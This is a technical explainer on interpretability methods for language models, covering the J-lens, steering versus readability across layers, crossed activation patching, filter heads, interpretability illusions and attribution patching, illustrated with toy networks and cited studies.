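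The J-lens can reveal more about an algorithm when researchers apply it to a model's components instead of its activations. Gurnee and colleagues used a *transcoder*, a network trained to imitate an MLP layer with sparsely active features. As in an SAE, an encoder detects each feature and a decoder writes it. For one feature, the J-lens gave these words:

- **Encoder:** "water" in several languages, and common French words such as "avec" and "une"
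- **Decoder:** "eau", the French for "water", and fragments that begin with "ea"

The feature seems to combine the concept of water with evidence that the text is French, and then write the start of the French word for water. Features for "love" and "game" had the same pattern. This resembles the toy network, with water as the operand and French as the gate. The passage's language is content, but for this feature it also selects an operation.

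The words alone don't show the feature's threshold, so we can't tell from them whether it needs both inputs. To find out, we could measure its activity on English text about water, French text about something else, and French text about water.

### Missing words and unreadable layers

The J-lens has one vector per token, so it can't directly name a concept that takes several tokens. For example, it gives "black" for "blackmail" and "phot" for "photosynthesis". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists this among the lens's main limitations.

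The J-lens may miss operations more often than objects, since many operations have no short name. In the calculation (4 + 17) * 2 + 7, "doubled" appeared in the J-lens, but no direction appeared for adding seven, which has no single-word name. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may have merged "add" and "7" into one operation that the lens has no word for.

They tried to extend the vocabulary with a *template lens*. For each of about 12,700 words, they averaged the model's activations at the end of passages that the word would naturally continue, subtracted the average for other words, and adjusted for how activations usually vary. The template lens could read words of several tokens, and swapping Tchaikovsky for Beethoven changed the model's answer about a composer's nationality from Russian to German. But it sometimes skipped ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does. It also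 needs a list of words in advance, which would be hard to write for operations such as "use the second fact instead of the first".

J-lens readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of a model. The early layers may not contain anything that the model could put into words, or the average Jacobian may be a poor approximation so far from the output. Yan and colleagues found that the approximation's error in Qwen3-8B was larger in earlier layers, which supports the second explanation. The noise seriously limits the J-lens's use for studying function vectors, because Nadaf's function vectors often worked best at early layers.

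Yan and colleagues also improved the lens by averaging only over the pairs of positions with the strongest effects. When they used the top 20% of pairs, an intermediate concept appeared among the top ten words at an average of 22.1 combinations of layer and position, up from 18.7.

The J-lens also works on open models, at least for simple concepts. *J-Space* (2026), an article with a small reproduction, tested it on Gemma 3 4B with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". "Spiders" appeared in the J-lens at layer 21 of 34, while the logit lens didn't show "spider" until after layer 26. The outside review reproduced several of the original experiments in Qwen 3.6 27B, with a lens fitted on just 25 prompts.

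Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the internals of language models, provides J-lenses for 36 open models. Its developers found that swaps in smaller models could easily be too strong, and that they had to swap at fewer layers to get the intended result. A swap in a small model may therefore fail because it is too strong, even when the lens has found the right direction.

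## The layer at which a direction acts and the layer at which an answer appears

A transformer's layers run in a fixed order, so researchers can also test how late in the model adding a direction still changes the answer. If it changes the answer only when many layers remain, those layers must be processing it further, and the direction probably doesn't encode the finished answer.

We can check this in the toy network by putting France in the input and making each change before or after the network's one later layer.

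| Change | Made before the later layer | Made after it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Add 1 to p (gate at 0) | Paris | Paris |
| Raise g from 0 to 1 | Paris | neither |
| Replace France with Italy (gate at 1) | Rome | Paris |

The answer direction p works both before and after the layer that reads g, while g works only before it. But the change from France to Italy, which is a change of content, also works only before that layer. The layers at which g works can therefore show that g doesn't encode an answer, but not that it encodes a process.

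### Comparing steering with readability

To apply this argument to a real model, researchers compare two curves. The steering curve plots how often the model gives the right answer when they add a vector at each layer. The readability curve plots how often a lens decodes the right answer at each layer. An answer direction should work at layers where the answer is readable. If a vector works only at much earlier layers, its effect must depend on further computation.

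Nadaf made this comparison for function vectors and found, as the main result, that steering worked best at layers 2–8, while answers became readable with the logit lens only at about layers 28–32. The results for individual tasks vary more. In the instruction-tuned Llama, which has 32 layers, the vector for capitals worked best at layer 5.2 on average across the eight wordings, and the answers became readable at layer 30. For past tenses, the corresponding layers were 13.8 and 24. In the base model, the antonym vector worked best at layer 11. Nadaf argues that we should expect such gaps if the vector specifies a computation that takes many layers to carry out.

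The layer at which steering stops working would be more informative than the best layer. Nadaf picked the best layer from a sweep, so if steering works about equally well at several layers, one or two extra correct answers can decide which counts as best. A vector could also do best at layer 5 and still work when added at layer 30, in which case its effect wouldn't depend on the layers in between.

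The paper is also inconsistent about where steering works best. In a separate experiment, Nadaf copied activations between steered runs, and this worked best at layers 24–32 in the instruction-tuned Llama and 22–36 in Gemma. The paper says steering works best at largely the same layers, which doesn't fit the range of 2–8.

Vectors for a single answer follow a very different pattern across layers. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) took the average activation on prompts with a particular answer, such as "Thursday", and subtracted the average on prompts with other answers. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, the logit lens had zero accuracy up to layer 15, then improved sharply between layers 18 and 24. Steering improved over the same layers. For example, a vector for "Paris" redirected prompts about London at layer 22 but had no effect at the middle layer. Across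 layers, the rank correlation between logit lens accuracy and steering success was 0.72–0.87, depending on the task. Both rise with depth, but the correlation was still about 0.51 after Billa controlled for depth.

The contrast supports the timing argument, since both studies found their vectors by subtracting averages. But the studies used different models and tasks. A better comparison would extract both kinds of vector from the same model and prompts.

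Both studies calculated a new vector at each layer, so moving to an earlier layer changes the vector as well as leaving more computation to come. The vector can't contain information that the model hasn't computed yet, so an answer vector may fail at layer 5 because the activations there don't contain an answer yet.

### Errors in the curves

The readability curve depends heavily on the decoder. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, a small trained network decoded the next item in sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday" from layer 5 with 91% accuracy, while the logit lens scored zero at that layer. Nadaf's probe for capitals in base Llama did best at layer 2, earlier than the best layer for steering. Probes can do some of the computation themselves, so neither result establishes that the answer was already present at those layers. But using these decoders instead of the logit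 lens would remove most or all of the gap.

For some concepts, the information that a trained probe detects does not first appear at a late layer. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tested probes for concepts such as truthfulness and sentiment in three models. From three eighths of the way through each model onward, the probes' scores varied by at most 0.04 between layers, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

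A content direction can also act before its word is readable. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) steered Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that handles text, sound and images, towards emotions such as joy and anger. Steering worked best at layer 19, but the logit lens didn't consistently show the emotion's name until layer 23. If a direction acts a few layers before the answer is readable, that is therefore only weak evidence that it encodes a process. The order was reversed in another model, MiniCPM, where a probe worked best at layer 10 and steering at layer 19.

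*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* suggests that the success of steering is roughly the product of how readable the information is and how much the later layers can still change. If readability rises with depth while the room for change shrinks, steering could work best in the middle layers for almost any kind of direction.

Steering can also fail at a layer because later layers undo the change. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering at a single layer shifted a model's state towards happiness, but the shift disappeared within a few layers. When the researchers steered at a range of layers, the shift lasted until the output. A model may therefore use a direction at a layer even if the steering curve is low there.

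### Swapping an intermediate step and swapping the answer

A more direct test changes an intermediate step and the final answer in the same question, and compares the layers at which each change works. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. Swapping the J-lens vectors for "spider" and "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this type, swaps produced the expected answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

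In successful trials on Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate step took effect a median of about 17 percent earlier than swapping the answer. Gurnee and colleagues number layers from 0 to 100 by depth, so this probably means 17 percentage points of the model's depth. If the "spider" vector overlaps with the vector for "8", and the intermediate swap works by changing the answer directly, both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

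Another possible explanation, discussed in the outside review of the J-lens, is that a model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne might combine a general "French" direction with a "capital city" direction, without first identifying the country. If so, swapping "France" and swapping "Paris" should be about equally effective at the same layers. The gap in Sonnet counts against this, but when the reviewers repeated the experiment in Qwen 3.6 27B, the two swaps were about equally effective on some prompts.

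When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) * 2 + 7, the J-lens ranked 21 first at around layer 71 and 42 first about eight layers later. The answer, 49, ranked first only in the final layers. Gurnee and colleagues measured 25 evenly spaced layers, so 42 ranked first only two measurements after 21.

They also confirmed the order without using the J-lens. To replace 21 with another number, they averaged activations over prompts where the sum in brackets had that value, subtracted the average for prompts where it was 21, and added the difference at a single layer. This changed the answer around layer 71 but not much earlier or later. The same method worked for 42 around layer 79, and for 49 only in the last few layers.

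Each of these windows probably opens when the model has computed the number and closes when later layers have used it. The number may remain in the residual stream after that, because layers only add to the stream. In the toy network, F is still 1 after the later layer has read it, but changing it no longer affects the answer. A readout can therefore include information the model no longer uses.

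By the time 42 appears, the model must already have both 21 and some instruction to double it, but the order in which 21, 42 and 49 appear doesn't show at which layers the operations between them act. Gurnee and colleagues swapped "doubled" for "tripled" across the whole upper half of the model, so their experiment doesn't show at which layer the doubling direction acts either.

### Early, middle and late layers

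Gurnee and colleagues divide the model's layers into three bands. In the "sensory" layers, up to about layer 38, J-lens readouts are mostly noise. In the "workspace" layers, from about 38 to 92, the top words often stay the same across neighbouring tokens, which suggests that they describe the topic or task. In the last few layers, the "motor" layers, the readouts become predictions of the next token.

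The division into workspace and motor layers may not separate directions that are part of the model's reasoning from directions that are answers as reliably as the names suggest. The boundaries come mostly from the J-lens, which may work badly in early layers. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this, and also note that measuring only some of the layers makes the boundaries look sharper than they are.

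They therefore looked for the first boundary without the lens. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" followed by a country, they replaced the country's input vector with a mixture of two countries, A and B:

input = (1 − α)e_B + αe_A

At each layer, they measured where the resulting activation lay on the line between the activations for pure B (0) and pure A (1). In early layers, this position rose smoothly as α increased. From about layer 38 onward, it stayed near 0 or 1 and jumped between them at a threshold value of α, as if the model had selected one country.

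So something does change in the model at about that depth, at least for country names. The change is more gradual than a single boundary, with most of the sharpening happening between layers 21 and 42. The experiment also doesn't rule out that earlier layers contain something the model could put into words.

### Second steps that start too late

Timing may also explain some of a model's mistakes. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model has to get from "Imagine" to John Lennon, then to Yoko Ono. To find where each name appeared, they used Patchscopes, a method that inserts an activation into a second prompt and has the model describe it. The table gives the average first layer at which this worked, for questions the model answered correctly.

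| Model | Layers | Lennon, read at "Imagine" | Lennon, read at the last token | Ono, read at the last token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 18.2 | 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 14.3 | 13.5 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 35.2 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 12.2 | 13.5 |

Biran and colleagues conclude that early layers identify Lennon and later layers use Lennon to find Ono. If the first step finishes too late, the remaining layers may not contain the knowledge needed for the second. To test this, they copied an activation from a later layer into an earlier one and ran the model from there. On questions the model had got wrong although it could recall both facts, this "back-patching" could produce the right answer in 32–66% of cases.

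In that figure, a question counts as rescued if any pair of layers worked. A 40-layer model has 780 pairs, so some successes may be luck. Still, the result fits the idea that Lennon is an operand, which is useful only if enough of the right layers follow it.

In the three LLaMA models in the table, Ono became readable at the last token at a slightly earlier layer, on average, than Lennon did. This may only be because the two averages cover different questions, since Patchscopes found Lennon there much less often than Ono.

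Later work found clearer reversals on longer questions. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used Patchscopes on questions with up to four steps. In Llama 3 8B, the final answer to four-step questions was readable at the last token from layer 4.2 on average, earlier than the first intermediate item, which was readable at its own position from layer 5.6. On two-step questions, the intermediate item came first as usual, at layer 4.6, and the answer followed at layer 10.1.

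Liu and colleagues propose that early layers recall many related facts in parallel at different tokens, and that attention in later layers selects among them. If so, the model could have a rough answer before it has worked through the steps.

Patchscopes may exaggerate this effect because it runs the inserted activation through more of the model's layers, which could complete a step that the original run hadn't reached. Biran and colleagues excluded questions that the model could answer with part of the question missing, while Liu and colleagues required only that it answer the full question and each step correctly, so some of the early answers may be guesses based on a few words. But if a model guesses early, an answer direction can exist long before the computation finishes, and the simple timing argument could lead us to misclassify it.

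*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) found a clearer order in a recurrent model, which runs layers repeatedly. At the word for the second relation, such as "spouse", the logit lens initially gave the relation. From layer 6, the relation's probability fell and the answer's rose. This shift is consistent with an operation giving way to its result, but the relation is also the input word at that position, so the early output of the lens may only reflect the input.

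### A country that acts early

Gurnee and colleagues showed that a direction can act early and still carry content. They gave Claude sentences that implied a country, such as one about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and asked it either to name that country or to name a different one. They removed the J-lens vector for the implied country at different depths.

Removing the "France" vector at layers 75–92 made the model less likely to say "France", whether it was asked to name the country or to avoid naming it. At those layers, the vector behaves like an answer direction. Removing it at layers 38–54 barely affected the model's ability to name France, but made the model about five times as likely to say "France" when asked not to. Removing another country's vector had a smaller effect.

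In the earlier layers, "France" seems to be an operand, the item the model has to avoid. It matters there because later layers use it, and we'd expect the same of a process direction. The layer at which a direction acts can therefore help distinguish an answer from the information and operations that produce it, but not an operand from an operation.

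## Patching between runs that differ in task and in input

To tell an operand from an operation, we can copy part of a model's state between two prompts that differ in both. This is a form of activation patching. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) illustrate activation patching with landmarks in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. They run a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save the activation of one component, such as an attention head. They then run the model on "The Colosseum is in", replacing the component's activation with the saved one. If the model answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component carries something that affects the answer.

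If both prompts ask for a location and only the operand differs, the component could carry either the operand (the Eiffel Tower) or the answer (Paris). Changing only the question causes a similar problem. If we copy the component's activation from a prompt about France's capital into one about France's currency, and the model outputs "Paris", the effect could come from a process direction or from an answer direction.

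### Crossing the task with the input

A crossed design changes both the task and the input. The model applies task A to item x in the donor run, which supplies the activation, and task B to item y in the recipient run. For example, the donor prompt might ask for the capital of France and the recipient prompt for the currency of Japan.

| Output after the patch | In symbols | What the activation carried |
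| --- | --- | --- |
| Yen | B(y) | Nothing that changed the answer |
| Tokyo | A(y) | The process of naming a capital |
| Euro | B(x) | The operand, France |
| Paris | A(x) | The answer, or both the task and the operand |

The toy network shows why an output of "Paris" has two explanations. The donor input is France with the gate at 1, and the recipient input is Italy with the gate at 0. Copying g before the later layer gives "Rome", and copying p after that layer gives "Paris". But copying F, I and g together before the later layer also gives "Paris", although the network hasn't computed an answer at that point.

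We can separate the two explanations by averaging the saved activation over several donors. Averaging over questions about the capitals of many countries keeps the task but averages out differences between countries, so the result should produce "Tokyo" if the activation carries the task. An average over many questions about France should produce "euro" if the activation carries the operand. We should leave Japan out of the first average and currencies out of the second, or the averages could contain the expected answers.

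The output may also be a mixture, so it helps to record the scores of all four answers and of words that fit neither prompt, such as "Rome" and "dollar". If Tokyo, Paris and Rome all rise equally, the activation contains a general push towards capitals. If Tokyo rises more than the other two, part of the effect depends on the input. If Paris and euro both rise, the activation probably carries France. A rise in "euro" alone is weaker evidence for France, because a direction for Germany would have the same effect. Items with unique answers are therefore better.

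### A condition carried in attention queries

*LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (Sen Sharma, Rogers et al., 2025) used a crossed design to study how models pick items from lists. Asked to find the fruit in "Bus, Peach, Scooter, Phone, Pen", Llama 3.3 70B answers "Peach". At the last token, some middle-layer attention heads attend mainly to the item that fits the instruction.

Sen Sharma and colleagues saved these heads' queries, which help determine where a head attends, at the end of a "find the fruit" prompt and inserted them into a "find the vehicle" prompt with a completely different list. The heads then attended to the fruit in the new list, so the queries carry the condition "is this a fruit?" The paper calls this condition a predicate and the heads that use it *filter heads*.

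To find these heads, Sen Sharma and colleagues trained a mask that switched patching on or off for each head. It selected 79 heads, fewer than 2% of the total. In 86.3% of 512 tests, patching these heads' queries made the fruit the highest-scoring item in the new list.

That score compares only items in the new list, so it doesn't measure whether the patch also promoted the donor's answer. A query that encoded "plum" might match "apple" better than "watch", and so look like a query for fruit in general. To rule this out, the researchers used donor prompts that asked for a fruit from a list that contained none. The patch still worked 80% of the time, which is strong evidence that the query encodes a process, since the donor run had no correct answer to copy.

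The same heads also worked for some other conditions:

| Condition | Success |
| --- | --- |
| Type of object | 86.3% |
| Person's profession | 83.6% |
| Country of a landmark | 57.6% |
| Person's nationality | 50.4% |
| Rhymes with a given word | 4.1% |

With an instruction before the list to recall the relevant countries or nationalities, success rose to 67.0% for landmarks and 62.5% for nationalities. The heads seem to need this information to be in the items' states already. Rhymes probably depend on a different mechanism.

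In Gemma 2 27B, queries also transferred between English, Spanish, French, Hindi and Thai, with success rates of 76–85%. In Llama, adding together the queries for "fruit" and "vehicle" made the model pick an item that was either a fruit or a vehicle in 65% of tests. Adding parts of function vectors can combine tasks in a similar way.

The keys carry information about the items. When Sen Sharma and colleagues patched in the "fruit" query and also swapped the fruit's key with another item's, the model chose the other item in 78% of tests. So the head applies the process encoded in its query to the items encoded in its keys.

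To test whether the model needs these heads, the researchers restricted the heads' attention to the marker at the start of the text. They did this separately for each task's set of heads, using only questions that the intact model answered correctly.

| Task | Heads removed | Accuracy without filter heads | Accuracy without random heads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pick the matching item | 79 | 22.5% | 99.6% |
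| Pick its letter in a multiple-choice list | 45 | 0.4% | 100% |
| Pick the first match | 81 | 13.1% | 97.3% |
| Pick the last match | 145 | 9.2% | 99.4% |
| Count the matches | 64 | 89.8% | 99.2% |
| Say whether there is a match | 21 | 98.6% | 99.2% |

The model clearly needs these heads to select an item, but hardly needs them to count matches or check whether a match exists. Removing a head also removes whatever it would have copied from the chosen item, so the low scores alone don't show that the model needs the predicate rather than the copied content. The query patches are better evidence that it needs the predicate.

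Only seven filter heads were also among the 79 heads most important for function vectors. Patching the queries of those function-vector heads almost never transferred the condition. This isn't surprising, because Todd and colleagues found that the outputs of such heads encode the task.

Some failures mixed process and content. The model sometimes chose the item in the same position as the donor's answer, such as the second in the list. Averaging the queries over versions of the donor prompt that put the answer in different positions raised success by 7–10 points.

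Sen Sharma and colleagues also tried patching the filter heads' outputs instead of their queries. This raised the scores of both the donor's answer and the item in the same position, so the outputs may carry content. But the two prompts contained the same items in a different order, so A(x) and A(y) were the same word. The heads could have been passing the predicate to later filter heads, and they treat the result as inconclusive.

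### The same task solved with stored content

When the question comes before the list, Llama answers just as accurately (99.3% in both cases), but patching queries between such prompts hardly ever works. Sen Sharma and colleagues suggest that the model checks each item as it reads the list and stores the result, which they call a *match flag*, in that item's state.

To remove the flags, they replaced each item's states with states for the same word from a text with no question. Accuracy fell to 46.1% when the question came first but stayed at 96.1% when it came last.

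They also moved the flag by taking one item's states from a prompt in which it was the right answer, and every other item's states from prompts in which those items were wrong. They then took the state at the end of a prompt with a different question and copied it into the recipient run. When the question came first and they copied this state at early or middle layers, the model consistently chose the flagged item, even though it answered neither the donor's question nor the recipient's. When the question came last, moving the flag had little effect.

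The same task can depend on a process carried to the end of the prompt or on content stored with each item, such as a flag. With flags, the model still needs a process for choosing the flagged item, but that process doesn't have to specify fruit or vehicles. A patch at the last token can therefore miss a predicate that the model has already applied elsewhere, so a negative result applies only to the positions tested.

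The two mechanisms can also operate together. In Llama, patching queries from prompts with the question first into prompts with the question last worked 39.8% of the time, so the model still carries some of the predicate when it mainly uses flags.

### The same operand under different questions

We can also test for an operand by making the same change while varying the recipient's question. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* did this by swapping France for China. In the notation of the crossed design, the answers were B(x) for three different tasks B.

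The full test tried 12 swaps on each of 16 questions, four per category. Counting each question separately, 76 of 192 trials succeeded (101 at double strength). The number of swaps that worked for all four questions in their category would better show whether a direction works as a general operand.

Unlike patching, a J-lens swap exchanges only amounts already in the recipient's state, so it has little effect when the original item's vector is weakly present. Gurnee and colleagues found that the vectors for number words were the weakest.

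They give two possible explanations for the failures with number words. The model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in directions that don't match the vectors for the corresponding words. In either case, the model could still have an operand for the number. We could look for one by patching in the average activation for a different number, as Gurnee and colleagues did for the intermediate results of a sum. If the answer changed as expected for several questions, the activation would contain an operand that the J-lens swap had missed.

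### Changing language and concept separately

Translation suits a crossed design because the output language is part of the task and the concept is the operand. In *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024), Dumas and colleagues patched activations between translation prompts that differed in both. For example, the donor task might be to translate "book" into French, and the recipient task to translate "lemon" into German. They found that patching could change the language without changing the concept, which here would give "citron", the French for "lemon". At later layers, the patch transferred both, which would give "livre". That output is A(x), the donor run's own answer, so by itself it doesn't show whether the later state contains a finished answer or a language and a concept that the model has yet to combine.

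Gurnee and colleagues changed the concept but kept the language the same. They asked Claude, in Chinese, for the opposite of "small". Before the model answered in Chinese, the J-lens gave "big" and "bigger" in English. Replacing the vectors for these words with those for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long", so the English-word vectors acted as operands for the translation into Chinese. Swapping Spanish for French changed the language but kept the concept, turning "Hola" into "Bonjour".

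### When a patch creates a signal

Patching a whole component copies everything it contains. To test a single direction, researchers can replace only the part of the activation that lies along it. For a direction v of length 1, the new activation is

h_new = h_recipient + (v · h_donor − v · h_recipient) v

Makelov and colleagues show that this can make a component seem to carry information that the model doesn't use. Their example is a small network that turns an input x into three numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second number plus the third. The output is always x, and only the third number contributes to it.

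Now let v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 and patch from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1. The activation changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The direction appears to carry the input, but only because the patch turned a difference in the first number, which never affects the output, into a change in the second, which is 0 in every unpatched run.

They found a similar case in GPT-2 small, using unfinished sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. If a sentence introduces Mary and John and then has John giving away milk, the model should answer "Mary", the name that appears only once. Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal about which position to avoid, and that later heads use this signal to choose a name. The signal acts as a process direction, since the name it favours depends on the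 sentence.

Makelov and colleagues trained one direction in the layer 8 MLP and another in the residual stream to reverse this signal. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

| What they patched | MLP | Residual stream |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
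| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, the disconnected part is the part that the layer's output weights map to zero. In the residual stream, it is the part that three important later heads don't read. Most of the MLP direction's effect depended on its disconnected part, which couldn't influence the output by itself, and patching the whole MLP didn't reverse the signal at all. There was even a direction with a stronger effect after the MLP's weights were replaced with random numbers.

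Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that a correct direction can fail the same test. In the small network, the direction (0, 0, 1) carries the input, but part of it, (0, −0.4, 0.8), is disconnected from the output because 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. Patching along only the remaining part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. So even if a direction loses its effect when we remove its disconnected part, it may not be spurious.

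They also interpret the MLP result as a failed search, since patching changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues answer this kind of objection by arguing that several components contribute to the signal, so a single component is important if patching it removes nearly half the preference. The random weights are better evidence that the direction is spurious, because they suggest that the search would have succeeded whatever the MLP had learned.

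Makelov and colleagues ran another experiment on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower and trained each direction on one pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that patching along such a direction may only make the model give the donor's answer, which would be A(x) in the crossed design. Testing the direction on new facts and new questions would reveal this.

The two groups obtained similar results when they looked for the signal about names. Wu and colleagues changed 70% of answers by patching in the residual stream, but only 4% in the MLP. It is therefore sensible to search in the residual stream, test on new examples, and compare patching the direction with patching the whole component. If patching the direction changes the answers but patching the whole component doesn't, the direction may be spurious. It could also be one of two real signals that normally cancel out, although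 Makelov and colleagues consider this less likely.

### When later layers compensate

A patch can also fail even though the component matters. McGrath and colleagues reported in 2023 that when they disabled one part of a model, later components sometimes compensated for it. This *self-repair* can hide a head's importance.

Sen Sharma and colleagues had a related problem when they patched filter heads one at a time. The other filter heads still carried the recipient's predicate, and backup mechanisms may also have helped restore the original answer. They therefore trained a mask to choose a set of heads. In a comparison of sets of 79 heads, the mask's set worked better than sets chosen by the heads' individual effects or attention patterns.

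To control for compensation by later layers, researchers can simultaneously patch all the components that might do the same job. Freezing the later layers would also prevent compensation, but it would make a process direction seem to have no effect, because the direction depends on those layers to carry out its operation. Researchers should therefore freeze only the suspected backup heads.

Training a mask also carries the risk of selecting heads that happen to work only on the training examples. Testing the heads on a new kind of condition helps to rule this out. The filter heads' 83.6% success on professions is reassuring because the mask was trained only on types of object.

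### States that no prompt produces

A crossed patch combines parts of two runs in a way that may never occur on an ordinary prompt. In GPT-2, for example, the output of the layer 8 MLP normally distinguishes only weakly between the two orders of names. After the patch along the trained direction, it distinguished them strongly and the opposite way.

A state can also be mixed across positions. The prompts for filter heads ended with "Answer" and a colon. Patching only the colon leaves the recipient's predicate at the "Answer" token, where later layers may still use it. This had only a small effect, as success was 81.9% when patching only the colon and 86.3% when patching both tokens.

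A simple control is to patch from a donor that has the same task and item as the recipient but different wording. The answer should stay the same. If it doesn't, the patch is probably disrupting the model.

The crossed design also lets us compare a patched run with an ordinary run that gives the same answer. Suppose patching "name the capital" into a question about Japan's currency gives "Tokyo". We can ask the model directly for Japan's capital and record the activations in its later layers. We can then repeat the patch while keeping later neurons within the range of activations they show on such direct questions, as Liu and Chen did for steering. If the model no longer answers "Tokyo", the patch may have worked through an unusual mechanism.

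### Maps that can fit almost any algorithm

Researchers sometimes use patching to test a complete account of how a model solves a task. They write down an algorithm with intermediate variables, such as "find the country, then name its capital", and look for parts of the network that correspond to each variable. If patching those parts always has the same effect as changing the variables, the algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network.

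A variable may be spread across many neurons, so researchers transform the activations with a learned function, called an alignment map, patch the result, and then convert it back. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, almost any algorithm will fit any network that solves the task.

The proof assumes that the network never loses information about its input, that for every possible output each layer has some activation that can produce it, and that the number of possible inputs is countable. It also assumes that the algorithm's steps can fit the order of the network's layers. Under these conditions, the map can work like a lookup table, identifying each pair of inputs from their activations and sending the patched state to one that produces the output the algorithm requires. The fit then depends more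 on the map than on how the network normally works.

The same problem appeared in experiments that tested an algorithm for the task with two names. One variable in the algorithm records the order of the names. With a complex map, the patched outputs matched the algorithm 100% of the time in language models with random weights, which can't do the task. With linear maps, which can only take weighted sums, the match was close to perfect only in a fully trained model.

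The control is to fit the same kind of map to a network with random weights. If that map works equally well, the result is not evidence that the trained network uses the algorithm. Limiting the map to linear functions also helps, but could miss variables that the network represents nonlinearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation (2025)* reports that researchers had not yet found such a variable in a pretrained large language model, although this may partly be because most methods look for linear ones.

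Even with linear maps, researchers can find a relationship that the model doesn't use. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a neuron to a language model that records whether a sentence's subject is a man or a woman. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect the output. But a direction halfway between this neuron and the direction that controls whether a verb is singular or plural would seem to link the two. Patching along it from "The woman next to the counter" into "The man next to the counter" could change the next word from "is" to "are".

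They found that trained linear maps can make such false links in real models, both for grammatical agreement and for two-digit addition. The part that changes the output can be one that the model normally uses, unlike the second number in Makelov and colleagues' network.

A crossed patch could be misleading in the same way. Suppose one direction distinguishes questions about capitals from questions about currencies but has no effect on later layers, while another makes the model name a capital. Patching along a mixture of the two could change "yen" to "Tokyo". The second direction would be a real process direction, but the patch wouldn't show that the model uses the first direction to set the second. To check for this, we can train the same kind of map to link features that should be unrelated, such as a subject's gender and a verb's number. If this map succeeds about as often as the original,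 the change to "Tokyo" is weak evidence that the model uses the mixed direction to carry the task.

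## Attributing an output to a direction

Activation patching needs a separate run of the model for every component it tests. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *AtP* that Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, so testing them all would take billions of runs. Attribution methods use far fewer runs to estimate how much each component or direction contributed to an output, usually one token's logit.

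### Direct and indirect effects

The simplest method is *direct logit attribution*. Every layer adds its result to the residual stream, so the final state is a sum of everything the components wrote, and each logit is a sum too. If a component wrote the vector c, its contribution to a token's logit is

contribution = (c · w) / s

where w is the token's row in the unembedding and s is the number by which the final normalisation divides the state on this prompt. For a direction v present in amount α, c is αv. Projecting v onto the vocabulary uses the same dot product without α, so only direct logit attribution measures how much v contributed on a given prompt.

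This contribution is v's *direct effect*. The *total effect* is the full change in the logit when we add the direction and let later layers respond, and the *indirect effect* is the part that passes through those layers:

total effect = direct effect + indirect effect

In the toy network, the effects on the logit for Paris are:

| Change | Total | Direct | Indirect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add 1 to p | 1 | 1 | 0 |
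| Raise g from 0 to 1, with France in the input | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Put France in (raise F from 0 to 1), with the gate at 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

A direction with a large total effect and a small direct effect probably isn't an answer direction. But the gate and the operand have identical rows, so we still have to vary the input to tell them apart.

The inference doesn't work for directions at earlier tokens. If the model stores "Paris" at an earlier token and an attention head copies it to the final token, the direction at the earlier token has no direct effect on the output, although it carries the answer.

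Direct and indirect effects can also have opposite signs. Kramár and colleagues found two components whose direct effects were about 5 and 12 times their total effects, so later layers must have cancelled most of their contribution. A direction with a large direct effect may therefore have little influence on the answer.

### Estimating a patch from its gradient

*Attribution patching* estimates total effects. Suppose a component's activation is a in one run and a′ in another, and m is the score we care about, such as the logit for Paris. The estimated effect of replacing a with a′ is

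estimate = (a′ − a) · (gradient of m at a)

The gradient measures how quickly *m* changes in response to small changes in each number in *a*. One backward pass calculates it for every component, so estimating the effect of every patch takes only that pass and two ordinary runs.

The estimate assumes that m changes at a constant rate from a to a′, but a gate breaks this assumption. With France in the toy network's input, raising g from 0 to 1 takes the later layer's sum from −0.5 to 0.5. The gradient is 0 while the sum is below zero, because a tiny change in g has no effect there, and 1 once the sum is above zero.

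| Method | Change in the logit for Paris |
| --- | --- |
| Patching g from 0 to 1 (true effect) | 0.5 |
| Gradient at g = 0 | 0 |
| Gradient at g = 1 | 1 |
| Average gradient between g = 0 and g = 1 | 0.5 |

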